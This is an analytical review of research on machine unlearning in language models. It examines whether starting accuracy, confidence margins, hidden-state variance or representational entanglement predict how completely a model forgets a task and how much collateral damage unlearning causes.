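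However, the gain and the drop are both calculated from the score after fine-tuning, so some correlation between them is almost inevitable. A large drop also doesn't mean that forgetting is complete. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in one language and then falls to 0.5, while in another it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and falls back to 0.1. The first language has the larger drop (0.4 compared with 0.1), but only the second has lost everything it gained.

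*GONE* (2026) reports a result similar to the contrast between the two parts of ARC. In Llama 3 8B, common-sense relations were much harder to unlearn than specific facts from Wikidata, a large public database. The paper suggests that common-sense knowledge is more deeply embedded in the weights. This fits the idea that elementary material can be hard to remove, but the paper compares kinds of knowledge, not levels of accuracy. The method with the highest unlearning score also made the model worse at answering conceptual questions in general.

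Cheng and colleagues used the model's internal pathways to class examples as easy or hard to unlearn. Their score for successful removal, averaged over four unlearning methods, was 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. The main results give a single score of 22.0 before unlearning, rather than one for each set. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before unlearning, if the model knew the answers in the hard set better.

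Researchers now tend to look for causes of difficulty other than starting accuracy. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists properties that earlier work had linked to hard forget sets. The list includes strong memorisation, overlap with retained material and the circuits involved, but not starting accuracy.

Accuracy is still useful before unlearning begins, for checking that there is something to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026) builds forget sets from a model's own outputs about a subject, then discards questions that the model cannot answer reliably. In a test with 20 invented authors, this filtering reduced the set from 757 questions to 300 and matched it more closely to the facts the model had been trained on. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) applies the same principle to models that handle both images and text, with a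 benchmark designed to ensure that a model has learned about its invented people before anyone tries to remove them.

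## Does confidence in the right answer over wrong ones predict it?

Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to forget more on tasks where they had initially been less confident. The relation is loose, and they describe its strength inconsistently. A simple calculation supports the idea that confident answers take longer to unlearn, but also shows that a model can lose its confidence without becoming less accurate.

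### Relative confidence and the margin

The probability a model gives an answer is a poor measure of how sure it is, because a long or oddly worded answer gets a low probability even when the model clearly prefers it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the right answer with the distractor. They give no formula, but the natural one is a share:

relative confidence p = P(right) / (P(right) + P(distractor))

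If a model gives the right answer a probability of 3% and the distractor 1%, its relative confidence is 75%. The margin m expresses the same comparison as log-odds:

m = ln(P(right) / P(distractor)) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The margin is zero at even odds and negative when the model gives the distractor a higher probability. It is 0.4 at 60% confidence, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The nine-point rise from 90% to 99% more than doubles the margin that training has to overcome. Dutta and colleagues measured margins in compressed models as differences between probabilities, so their figures are not comparable with these.

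When a question has more than two options, the natural comparison is between the model's confidence in the right answer and its confidence in the strongest wrong one. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the gap between the two after unlearning, in a model that handles both images and text. The test forces the model to choose one of four letters, so refusals cannot lower its accuracy.

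On two-option questions, a model is correct exactly when its confidence in the right answer relative to the wrong one is above one half, provided that confidence and accuracy use the same adjustment for answer length. Zhang and colleagues' claim that confidence is distinct from difficulty, because it need not track whether the model answers correctly, is therefore too strong for these questions. Still, models with the same accuracy can differ widely in average confidence. A model with 90% accuracy could have an average relative confidence anywhere from 45%, if it barely favours the right answer when correct and is certain of the wrong one otherwise, to 95%, if it is certain when correct and barely favours the wrong answer otherwise. Confidence could therefore predict forgetting even though accuracy does not.

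### A weak predictor, or none?

Zhang and colleagues expected confidence to matter because a model that strongly prefers its answers might need a larger change to its weights to overcome that preference. They measured the model's average relative confidence on each task before forgetting and plotted it against the forget ratio. Tasks on which the model was less confident tended to have higher ratios.

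The abstract says that confidence "(weakly)" predicts forgetting, and the main text calls it "partially predictive". The plot's caption says that it predicts forgetting, without the qualification. The conclusion, however, states that neither confidence nor difficulty predicts whether a model forgets a task.

The paper does not report a correlation coefficient, so readers cannot determine from it whether confidence predicts forgetting. Even with a coefficient, a weak relation would be hard to distinguish from none with so few tasks. The most reasonable reading is that low confidence goes with more forgetting, but the relation is too weak for a developer to predict what will happen on a particular task.

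It is also unclear whether the researchers measured confidence before or after the first round of training on correct answers, which probably raised confidence on many tasks. They say only that they measured it before the forgetting procedure. Confidence may also be a proxy for another cause, such as how often the material appeared in the model's original training data.

Within a task, however, confidence did not predict which questions the model would forget. Feng and colleagues do divide by an example's initial log probability in their MRD score.

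### A simple model of random-label training

The following calculation is an illustration of the hypothesis for a single question, not a result from Zhang and colleagues. It assumes that training acts directly on the margin, in many small steps. The sigmoid function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), turns a margin back into a relative confidence. Random labels push the margin towards zero in proportion to p − ½, or σ(m) − ½, so at a learning speed k the margin changes at the rate

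dm/dt = −k(σ(m) − ½) = −(k/2) tanh(m/2)

Integrating this gives the time the margin takes to fall from m₀ to m₁:

t = (4/k) ln[sinh(m₀/2) / sinh(m₁/2)]

Here tanh and sinh are the hyperbolic tangent and sine. Zhang and colleagues use 60% confidence as their threshold when they record how quickly a model forgets individual examples, so it is a convenient end point. Falling to 60% takes about 7.5/k from 90%, 12.7/k from 99% and 17.4/k from 99.9%. If a question that started at 90% took 50 epochs, one that started at 99% would take about 85, and one that started at 99.9% would take about 116, more than the 100 epochs the researchers allowed.

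So far the calculation agrees with the hypothesis, but the push weakens as the model approaches even odds. Falling from 60% to 51% takes another 9.3/k, longer than the fall from 90% to 60%. The margin shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so the model still chooses the right answer at 51% confidence, just as it did at 99%. Questions that the model got wrong stay wrong for the same reason.

In this idealised case, confidence almost disappears while accuracy does not change. The calculation explains why confident answers might take longer to weaken, but not why accuracy on eight tasks fell to 50%.

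### Confidence matters more under some methods than others

The same calculation gives very different times for other training objectives. With flipped labels, every update trains the model to give the distractor. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right answer without training the model towards any particular wrong one.

| Method | Speed at which the margin falls | From 90% to 60% | From 99% to 60% | Can the answer change? |
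|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | k(p − ½) | 7.5/k | 12.7/k | No |
| Flipped labels | kp | 2.3/k | 4.8/k | Yes |
| Gradient ascent | k(1 − p) | 9.3/k | 102/k | Yes |

Raising the initial confidence from 90% to 99% multiplies unlearning time by about 1.7 for random labels, 2.1 for flipped labels and 11 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent barely changes a very confident answer at first, then speeds up as confidence falls and continues past even odds.

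*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) identifies the same feature in real language models. Gradient ascent in effect divides each token's update by the token's current probability, so tokens that the model has already largely forgotten get too much weight. The paper corrects this by multiplying the update by a power of that probability. Even a power of 0.1 notably improved unlearning, but large powers could stop unlearning too early. A result about confidence under gradient ascent may therefore not hold for unlearning with random labels.

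Training on flipped labels also tests the hypothesis. In the calculation, it eventually reverses every answer, however confident the model was. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it, the tasks that had been hard to unlearn with random labels were still hard to unlearn when the model was tested on new questions. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting the effect to spread beyond the training questions, which the calculation leaves out.

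### Shared weights, noise and longer answers

Training changes a network's margins only through its weights, which many questions share. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) derives the average effect of training on labels picked at random from two options, in a toy network where all examples share weights. In a full language model, how much an update affects a new question depends on how similarly the network processes that question and the ones it was trained on.

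In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied this kind of transfer while correcting a model's mistakes one at a time. They show that, for small updates, the change in one example's logits approximately equals the change in another's multiplied by a measure of how much the two examples' gradients overlap. In one case, they corrected FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on a question about research methods. This lowered the logits of "Not" and "Duplicates" on that question by 3.38 and 3.78, which did not matter because neither word was a likely answer.

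About a tenth of the change carried over to an unrelated question, which asked whether two sentences about losing weight were duplicates. "Duplicates" had led "Not" by only 0.07 logits, and it lost 0.14 more than "Not" did, so the model's answer became wrong. A simplified forecasting method based on such transfers worked reasonably well on BART0, another language model, but failed on FLAN-T5. A small margin makes an answer easier to change, but predicting which answers will change also requires a good estimate of how much of an update will carry over to them.

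Suppose we add transfer to the simple model, so that half of each change in the training questions' margins carries over to new questions, and that all margins start at 4.6 (99% confidence). By the time the training questions are close to even odds, the new ones have lost 2.3 and the model is still 91% confident in them. But if a new question instead started with a margin of 1, losing the same 2.3 would make the model get it wrong. High confidence on the training questions means training pushes their margins down for longer, which could increase forgetting on less confident questions elsewhere. A task's average confidence does not show how its margins are distributed.

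Random labels also add noise, because each one pushes the margin up or down and only the average push is smooth. If a single update moves the margin by 0.05 near even odds, the random movements build up to a typical size of about 0.22, equivalent to 55–56% confidence. Once the remaining margin is that small, the most recent labels largely determine which answer the model gives, so noise can lower accuracy even where the average push cannot.

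*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) examines how this noise spreads in a simplified model whose loss has a single lowest point. Retained examples that overlap more with the forget set can have noisier logits.

The training loss also covers the whole text of an answer, not just the choice between two options. The model can lower it by moving probability from irrelevant text to both options, which leaves the margin between them unchanged. The researchers also capped the size of each update, which can shrink the largest ones.

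For tasks that require a chain of reasoning, confidence in the final answer may be a poor guide, because it can rise while accuracy falls. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) used gradient ascent to unlearn reasoning ability that a model had gained through reinforcement learning. When the method updated all the weights, the average log probability of the tokens in the worked solutions fell by 0.143. For the tokens of the final answers it rose by 0.975, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in probability. The model still solved fewer problems, presumably because it no longer reliably produced the reasoning that led to those answers.

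### The margin account of forgetting during fine-tuning

Research on accidental forgetting offers a more developed theory of margins. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied why models get familiar facts wrong after learning new ones. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions about facts it knew well and 8,000 about facts it didn't know. Its accuracy on other facts it knew well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new material. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 95%.

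Their explanation treats the model's knowledge as a single store, W, that links subjects to answers. Each subject x has an internal representation, or key, k_x, and each answer y has an output direction, u_y. The score for an answer is

s_y(x) = u_y · W k_x

Learning a new fact changes W, which also changes the scores for other subjects in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the new subject's key. For example, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. Because the name resembles those of real cities, this also raises the score for Greece when the model is asked about Milan. The model loses the fact that Milan is in Italy if Greece gains more on Italy than Italy's original margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and its strongest competitor's.

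Adding up the effects of many new facts gives an estimate of the risk:

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the original margin, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps with the new facts. The function g falls as its input rises, so a larger margin makes a fact harder to forget, while more overlap or a higher learning rate makes it easier to forget.

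The shape of g comes from the tail of a Gaussian distribution. If the disturbances from new facts had a standard deviation of one logit, a given competitor would overcome a margin of 1 about 16% of the time and a margin of 2 about 2% of the time. Four times as many new facts with the same average overlap would double the standard deviation, raising the risk at a margin of 2 to about 16%.

Kaplan and colleagues prove some of these steps and estimate others. They prove the formula for a single update, assuming that keys stay fixed and that the store works as a linear map. They also derive the average disturbance exactly and prove an upper limit on its variance. These results assume that the answers' output directions are random and that every new fact has a different answer, none of which matches the answer to the fact at risk. The variance limit also requires that the model did not already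 give any one answer too much probability across the new subjects. They acknowledge that their experiments break the conditions on answers, because many invented places share a country.

The Gaussian shape is a heuristic, which Kaplan and colleagues justify by noting that the disturbance is a sum of many small, uncorrelated terms. The short formula also drops the average disturbance and treats the upper limit on the variance as the actual variance. They therefore use the formula only to predict which facts are at greater risk, not the exact probability of losing them. The assumption of fixed keys is also doubtful, since they found that the representations of familiar places shifted during training, and more so when the new names resembled real ones.

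The main experiments support what the theory says about overlap. After the model learned a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on familiar facts fell by 39 points. When the names were random identifiers, it fell by at most four points at any scale. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 new facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for four types of name, ordered from least to most similar to real cities.

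These experiments did not vary the margin, and the closest test compares facts that the model answered correctly under every prompt with facts that it answered correctly only under some. Accuracy fell about 13 points on the consistently known facts and about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on the others. In two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell 11–12 points on the consistently known facts and 18–19 points on the others. This fits the prediction that a larger margin protects a fact, but consistency across prompts is only an indirect measure of the margin.

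The pattern did not extend to the facts that the model knew least well. Accuracy on these started at about 15–17% and was still about 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. The margin account can explain this, because when a model already prefers a wrong answer, the right answer has no margin to lose. It does not explain why accuracy on the same facts fell to 4–5% when the researchers trained the model only on facts it knew well, so that no new facts could interfere.

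The theory applies to unlearning only by analogy, because Kaplan and colleagues studied disturbances from unrelated facts, whereas unlearning pushes directly against the right answers. It still helps show how confidence could affect accuracy on new questions. If random-label training disturbs the answers to these questions unevenly, tasks with small margins will lose more correct answers, as Zhang and colleagues found.

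### Confidence and collateral damage

*UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found almost no correlation across topics (−0.021) between a model's confidence in the material to be forgotten and the collateral damage from unlearning it. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a target could be hard to forget without causing much damage elsewhere. The study also used gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO instead of random labels, and does not describe its confidence measure as relative to a distractor.

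The result is weak evidence even about collateral damage. The study grouped its main dataset into seven topics. If the correlation was computed from one point per topic, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.74.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that a model's confidence can affect how much training damages its other abilities. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied "confident conflicts", where a model strongly favours one token but the training data require another. During training, they ignored tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave the required token. This almost eliminated the loss of general abilities in their test.

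The full method gives less weight to tokens the model is more certain about. After training on mathematics, the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three general tests fell by 1.0 point with this method and by 4.6 points with standard fine-tuning. Its average mathematics score was almost the same with both methods.

A wrong random label creates the same kind of conflict when the model answers the question confidently. Random-label training might therefore cause more collateral damage on tasks where the model is confident, even if gradient ascent does not. Patil and colleagues also used a retain set and updated only a small part of one layer, which may have limited the damage regardless of the model's confidence.

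## Does the spread of internal representations, or the breadth of the task, predict it?

Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to forget a task more completely when its questions produced similar hidden states. They take this to mean that broad tasks are harder to forget than narrow ones. Patil and colleagues later applied the same measure to sets of facts and found that unlearning damaged other knowledge more when the hidden states varied more.

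### Calculating hidden-state variance

In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state at a question's last token consists of 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Hidden-state variance is the average squared distance of a task's points from their mean:

V = (1/n) × Σ |hᵢ − μ|²

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for question i, μ is the mean of the hidden states, and n is the number of questions. V also equals the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the coordinates.

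Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and four questions from a narrow task gave the points (4, 1), (6, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 2). Their mean is (5, 1) and each point lies one unit from it, so V is 1. Four questions from a broader task might give (1, 1), (9, 1), (5, −3) and (5, 5). The mean is the same, but each point lies four units from it, so V is 16.

A developer could run the calculation on a set of questions without knowing the correct answers, which accuracy and relative confidence both require. However, the calculation needs the model's hidden states, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

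### How well does variance predict forgetting?

Zhang and colleagues plotted each task's variance against its forget ratio, and tasks with lower variance tended to have higher ratios. As with confidence, they give no correlation coefficient, and they describe the strength of the relation inconsistently. They call the relation weak in the abstract and describe variance as "somewhat predictive" in the plot's caption. In the conclusion, after rejecting difficulty and confidence, they present variance without qualification as the only property that predicts forgetting. With so few tasks, a weak relation could easily be due to chance.

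They also name two different layers for the measurement, the penultimate in the main text and the fifth from last in the caption. They used the latter for their linear probes too. In a 32-layer model, these are the 31st and 28th layers. The typical size of hidden states changes from layer to layer, so the two variances may differ even for the same questions. They also don't say whether they measured variance before or after fine-tuning the model on correct answers. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try each combination of layer and timing.

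Variance is a property of a set of questions, so it doesn't measure how diffuse the circuit behind a single hard example is. None of the measures tested predicted which questions within a task a model would forget.

### Why forgetting might spread between similar questions

The spread of a task's hidden states could matter because it affects how much they overlap. In a simple linear model, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used for facts, updating on one question changes the score for another in proportion to the inner product of their hidden states.

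If every hidden state has a length of one, this inner product is the share of the change that carries over. Its average over all pairs of questions depends only on the variance:

average carry-over = |μ|² = 1 − V

With a variance of 0.2, an average of 80% of each change carries over to the task's other questions. With a variance of 0.9, only 10% does. (This calculation is an illustration, not a result from Zhang and colleagues.)

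Yes-or-no tasks complicate this question because an update that makes "yes" less likely on similar questions makes the model more confident in the right answer when that answer is "no".

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves related results for linear models. When gradient ascent removes one example, the extra error on another example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of the two examples' inner product. When a larger forget set is trained on random labels, the weights can change only along directions in the hidden states of the forget examples. If some combination of these hidden states exactly reproduces a new question's hidden state, that question's score falls to zero when the forget examples' scores do. Any part of the new question's hidden state that they cannot reproduce keeps its original effect on the score.

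The paper's experiments used image classifiers. After the researchers made a model forget the handwritten digit 9, its accuracy fell most on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9.

By this reasoning, the number of directions in which a task's questions vary should matter more than how far apart they are, but hidden-state variance does not distinguish the two. If two of a task's questions gave the point (1, 1) and two gave (9, 1), V would be 16, the same as in the broader task above. But these points vary in only one direction, so a few training examples would cover them all.

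### Does variance measure breadth?

Zhang and colleagues use variance as a measure of breadth because models tend to give similar texts similar hidden states. But several other things affect the variance.

The variance also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every hidden state quadruples the variance without making the task any broader. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each hidden state to length one, as *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* does before comparing forget and retain sets. Zhang and colleagues do not mention rescaling.

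The format of the answers may also affect the variance. In the last few layers, the hidden state at the end of a prompt largely reflects the model's prediction of the next word, so yes-or-no questions could produce two tight clusters, however varied their subjects. BoolQ's passages cover many topics, but its questions have only two possible answers, which might keep its variance low. It was among the tasks that fell to 50%. Some templates end every question with the same words, which could also lower the variance. Differences in prompt length could raise it if the model represents long and short prompts differently.

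Some of these features may affect forgetting itself. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tested whether unlearning facts about the Challenger disaster also affected unrelated questions with the same form, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race. With training questions adapted from an older benchmark, NPO lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the unrelated questions from 36% to 26%, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions only from 86% to 85%. Gradient difference lowered the two scores to 6% and 64%. A task with low variance could therefore be easy to forget because its questions have similar wording, even if they require a wide range of knowledge.

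The individual tasks give mixed support to the idea that breadth matters. MultiNLI takes its sentences from ten sources, including fiction and transcribed speech, while RTE uses news and Wikipedia. This fits the idea, because MultiNLI resisted forgetting and RTE did not, at least with 1,000 training examples. But breadth in the ordinary sense probably doesn't explain the gap between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, since both cover the same school subjects in the same format.

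A direct test would keep a task's questions the same, change only the prompt template, and check whether variance and forgetting change together. A measure of breadth that does not come from the model would also help, such as ratings by people who have read the questions.

### UPCORE and damage to other knowledge

Patil and colleagues used hidden-state variance to decide which examples to leave out of a forget set. They grouped short factual questions, such as which country Kyoto University is in, into seven topics of about 400 questions each. They used one topic as the retain set and made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn each of the other six separately, using gradient ascent, refusal training or NPO.

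The correlation between a topic's variance and the model's utility after unlearning was −0.714. Utility combines the probabilities the model gives to correct answers on material it should keep. The correlation is strong, but if it comes from one point per topic, its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.95 to 0.08. Variance also correlated negatively with five measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with values from −0.37 to −0.61, but these correlations come from the same few topics and so add little independent evidence.

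The better evidence comes from changing the variance. UPCORE, their method, removes the most unusual examples from the forget set before unlearning begins. It finds them with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen coordinates until each point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. The score for a point is

score = 2^(−h/c)

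where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. For 400 questions, c is about 11.1. A question that takes 11.1 splits to isolate has a score of 0.5, and one that takes half as many has a score of about 0.71. In the main experiments, UPCORE removed the 10% of questions with the highest scores.

To compare methods, Patil and colleagues plotted forgetting against performance on other material throughout training and measured the area under the curve. They report that UPCORE improved this area by 3 to 7 points, where a point is 0.01. The individual gains in their table over unlearning the full forget set range from 0.7 to 8.2 points. UPCORE also did better than removing 10% of the questions at random, so the benefit did not come just from using fewer examples. On a set of trivia questions, the gains were smaller, at 0.1 to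 3.3 points.

Results at a fixed stage of gradient ascent show how much damage remained:

| Forget set | Score on the forget set | Score on related facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| All questions | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

The first two scores measure how closely the model's answers match the reference answers. UPCORE preserved much more utility than the alternatives, but the model still lost most of its knowledge of related facts.

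Models also unlearned questions that were left out of the forget set. Under gradient ascent, the score on the questions that UPCORE removed fell from 1.00 to 0.053, and the score on randomly removed questions fell further, to 0.022. This fits the idea that forgetting carries over less to unusual examples, like those UPCORE removes. NPO showed the same pattern (0.231 and 0.206), but refusal training reversed it (0.127 and 0.169). *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports carry-over without UPCORE, finding that even a random 5% of a forget set can replace the full set.

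It is less certain that lower variance caused the improvement. Variance fell almost steadily as Patil and colleagues removed more questions, but the trade-off improved most at 10%, worsened at 20% and was fairly stable beyond 30%. They explain this by saying that removing questions protects other knowledge but also weakens forgetting. The improvement also depended on how they chose the outliers, because with two other outlier-detection algorithms the trade-off between forgetting and keeping related facts was slightly worse than with the full forget set.

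### How both results can be true

One study found that high variance was associated with weaker forgetting within the task, while the other found that it was associated with more damage outside the task. These findings are compatible, because a varied forget set could affect many parts of the model's knowledge without fully covering the task.

The linear model gives an example. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and a developer trains on 1,000 questions from one of two tasks. Questions from the narrow task vary in 10 directions, and those from the broad task vary in 3,000. If the questions vary equally in all of a task's directions, and unrelated texts point in random ones, the coverage would be as follows:

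| | Narrow task | Broad task |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that the training questions cover | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average share of a new question from the task that they cover | 100% | 33% |
| Average share of an unrelated text that they cover | 0.2% | 24% |

The shares are fractions of the hidden state's squared length. Training on the broad task would reach only a third of a typical new question from the same task, but it would also reach about a hundred times as much of an unrelated text. Real hidden states are less evenly distributed, and fine-tuning changes many layers at once, so only the direction of the effect is relevant here.

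One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. The common-sense tasks tended to resist forgetting, but training on random answers to them was generally more effective at making the model forget other tasks. The researchers did not test whether variance accounts for this.

The two studies also differ in ways that could matter. Zhang and colleagues compared different skills and tested the model on new questions, while Patil and colleagues compared topics within one kind of factual question and used a retain set during unlearning.

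In a larger study, *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found that forget sets did more collateral damage when their passages were more similar to each other, the opposite of what Patil and colleagues found. Su and colleagues built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics, unlearned each one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained a regression model to predict the damage to other passages. The best predictor was the distance between the forget set and the passages being tested, and damage fell as that distance grew.

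Differences in measurement may explain the conflict. Su and colleagues calculated similarity with a separate sentence encoder, so their figures do not describe the hidden states of the model undergoing unlearning. They also divided the damage by the amount of forgetting on the target passages, which Patil and colleagues did not do when they calculated utility.

The regression is also hard to interpret because many of its 80 features overlap. Variation in the length of the target passages has a coefficient of +0.044 when length is measured in characters and −0.050 when it is measured in words, although the two measures are nearly the same. The sign for similarity could be unreliable for the same reason. The study still suggests that predicting damage requires knowing how close the forget set is to the material the model should keep, as well as how spread out the set is.

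### The entanglement score

A measure from research on image classifiers combines spread and distance. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, define the entanglement score as

entanglement = (V_R + V_F) / (½ × (|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_F − μ|²))

V_R and V_F are the variances of the retain and forget sets, μ_R and μ_F are their means, and μ is the mean of all the examples. A high score means the sets are widely spread compared with the distance between their centres, so they are likely to overlap.

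If a forget set has a variance of 1, a retain set of the same size has a variance of 16, and their means are 8 units apart, then each mean lies 4 units from the overall mean and the score is 17/16, or about 1.1. If the means are only 2 units apart, the score rises to 17. Doubling all the hidden states would not change the score, because the numerator and denominator would both quadruple. For a given distance between the means, a forget set with more variance has a higher score, which is consistent with the damage that Patil and colleagues observed.

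Zhao and colleagues made image classifiers forget sets of 3,000 pictures with low, medium or high entanglement. They judged success by how closely the model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new pictures matched that of a retrained model. Every method did worse when entanglement was high, and training on random labels was among the worst affected. The researchers suggest that training a model to give the wrong label for one picture also changes its answer for similar pictures that it should still recognise.

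These sets were made by ranking the pictures by distance from the overall mean and taking groups from different parts of the ranking. The sets probably also differed in how typical their pictures were, so entanglement may not explain the whole effect.

### Testing entanglement in language models

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tried to reduce entanglement directly by adding a loss, CLReg, that pushes the hidden states of the forget set away from those of the retain set. On a benchmark of news articles, adding CLReg to SimNPO cut a variance-based entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1 and raised the overall unlearning score from 0.461 to 0.572. CLReg improved all five unlearning methods in the study on every benchmark.

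Because CLReg changes the unlearning procedure, these improvements could come from something other than the separation of hidden states. One experiment partly addressed this by separating the hidden states first, without trying to make the model forget anything, and then applying an unmodified unlearning method. This also improved the results.

A more controlled test varies the model and keeps the unlearning procedure the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. They let biology articles update only a small group of weights in each layer for part of the training, ranging from none of the steps in one model to all of them in another. The longer this restriction lasted, the more a model's representations of biology differed from those of other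 subjects, according to Zhao's score and two other measures.

The researchers then made all six models unlearn biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the least entangled ones, under both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Even under RMU, one of the more entangled models did about as well as the least entangled ones.

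This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage in language models, but the experiment did not change entanglement alone. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have altered other properties. The procedure was designed to concentrate knowledge of biology in a few weights, which might make that knowledge easier to remove even if the representations still overlapped. The models had only 254 million parameters. The study also measured only damage to other knowledge, not whether forgetting extended to new questions about biology.

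The training text can also affect how hard it is to separate what a model should forget from what it should keep. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts about invented people but varied how the training text presented them. Unlearning a fact was much harder when it shared a passage with facts the model had to keep. It was easier when the facts in a passage were in separate sentences, and when the model had to forget whole passages. The subject matter stayed the same, so its breadth cannot explain these differences.

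Connections between facts can have opposite effects under different unlearning methods. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) measured entanglement by how closely the people and things in a prompt were connected in the source texts, the Harry Potter books and Wikipedia articles about US senators. Before unlearning, four models recalled highly connected facts more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

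After training on generic replacements for the original text, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. The researchers suggest that connected facts share weights, so gradient ascent on one fact repeatedly disturbs the others.

To test for cause and effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to name more of the connected people and things. Recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 in the models trained on generic replacements, but fell from 0.13 to 0.04 in those trained with gradient ascent. But naming an extra person can also give the model a clue to the answer, or make the prompt more like the text it was trained to forget. The experiment therefore shows that prompt wording affects recall in opposite ways under the two methods, but it does not isolate the effect of how the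 model stores the facts.

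## How far does forgetting reach beyond the examples used for it?

Training a model to forget one task can make it worse at a different one. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on random answers to one task and then tested them on other tasks. How much a model forgot depended more on the task tested than on the task used for training. Similarly, later work on facts and texts found that models often retain other versions of the target, yet forget material that the developer wanted to keep.

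### Forgetting one task by training on another

The results form a grid with a row for each training task, a column for each tested task and a forget ratio in each cell. Each ratio can be split into four parts:

forget ratio = overall average + effect of the training task + effect of the tested task + remainder

The ratios differed most between tested tasks, whereas well-targeted forgetting would have produced high ratios only where the training task and the tested task were the same. Tests of grammar and entailment tended to have high ratios whichever task the model trained on, and common-sense tests tended to have low ones. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but began to answer entailment questions at random. Many tasks had higher ratios after the model trained on random answers to another task than after it trained on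 random answers to the same task.

Zhang and colleagues present the grid as a heat map but do not calculate how much of the variation each part explains. Two details of the method could also have produced some of the pattern.

The starting accuracy is unclear because the paper does not specify whether a model had learned the tested task from correct answers before it trained on random answers to another. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on an entailment task before fine-tuning on it and 85% afterwards. A copy fine-tuned only on science questions might still get 60%, having lost nothing. But if the ratio uses 85% as the starting accuracy, it comes to 0.25 / 0.35, or 0.71. Tasks that gain a lot from fine-tuning would then look easy to forget, whichever task the model was trained on.

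The stopping rule might also explain why training on common-sense tasks was better at making models forget other tasks. Training runs for all 100 epochs on a task that is hard to forget, but may stop much sooner on one that is easy to forget. If the same rule applied in the grid, models trained on common-sense tasks generally had more updates. Giving every training task the same number of updates would remove this difference.

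### Lost knowledge or a disrupted way of answering?

If the pattern is real, random-label training may disrupt a shared way of choosing answers more than it removes knowledge. A model has to judge the question and then turn that judgement into a preference for one of two options. Training on random labels could weaken the second step for many tasks at once. This would explain why the content of the training questions made so little difference, and why linear probes could still find the correct answers in the hidden states.

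However, ARC Easy has the same two-option format and still ended at 86%, so tasks would have to depend on the shared step to different degrees. A model might answer a science question correctly because the right phrase naturally continues the question, whereas an entailment test requires it to learn which label goes with which judgement. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since tasks with yes-or-no answers also fell by widely different amounts.

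Several experiments could test this idea, none of which Zhang and colleagues report:

- Train the model on random answers to meaningless questions. If its accuracy on entailment falls as far as it does with real questions, their content hardly matters.
- Once a model is at chance on RTE, train it on correct answers to an unrelated task in the same format. If its accuracy on RTE recovers, it probably never lost the knowledge.
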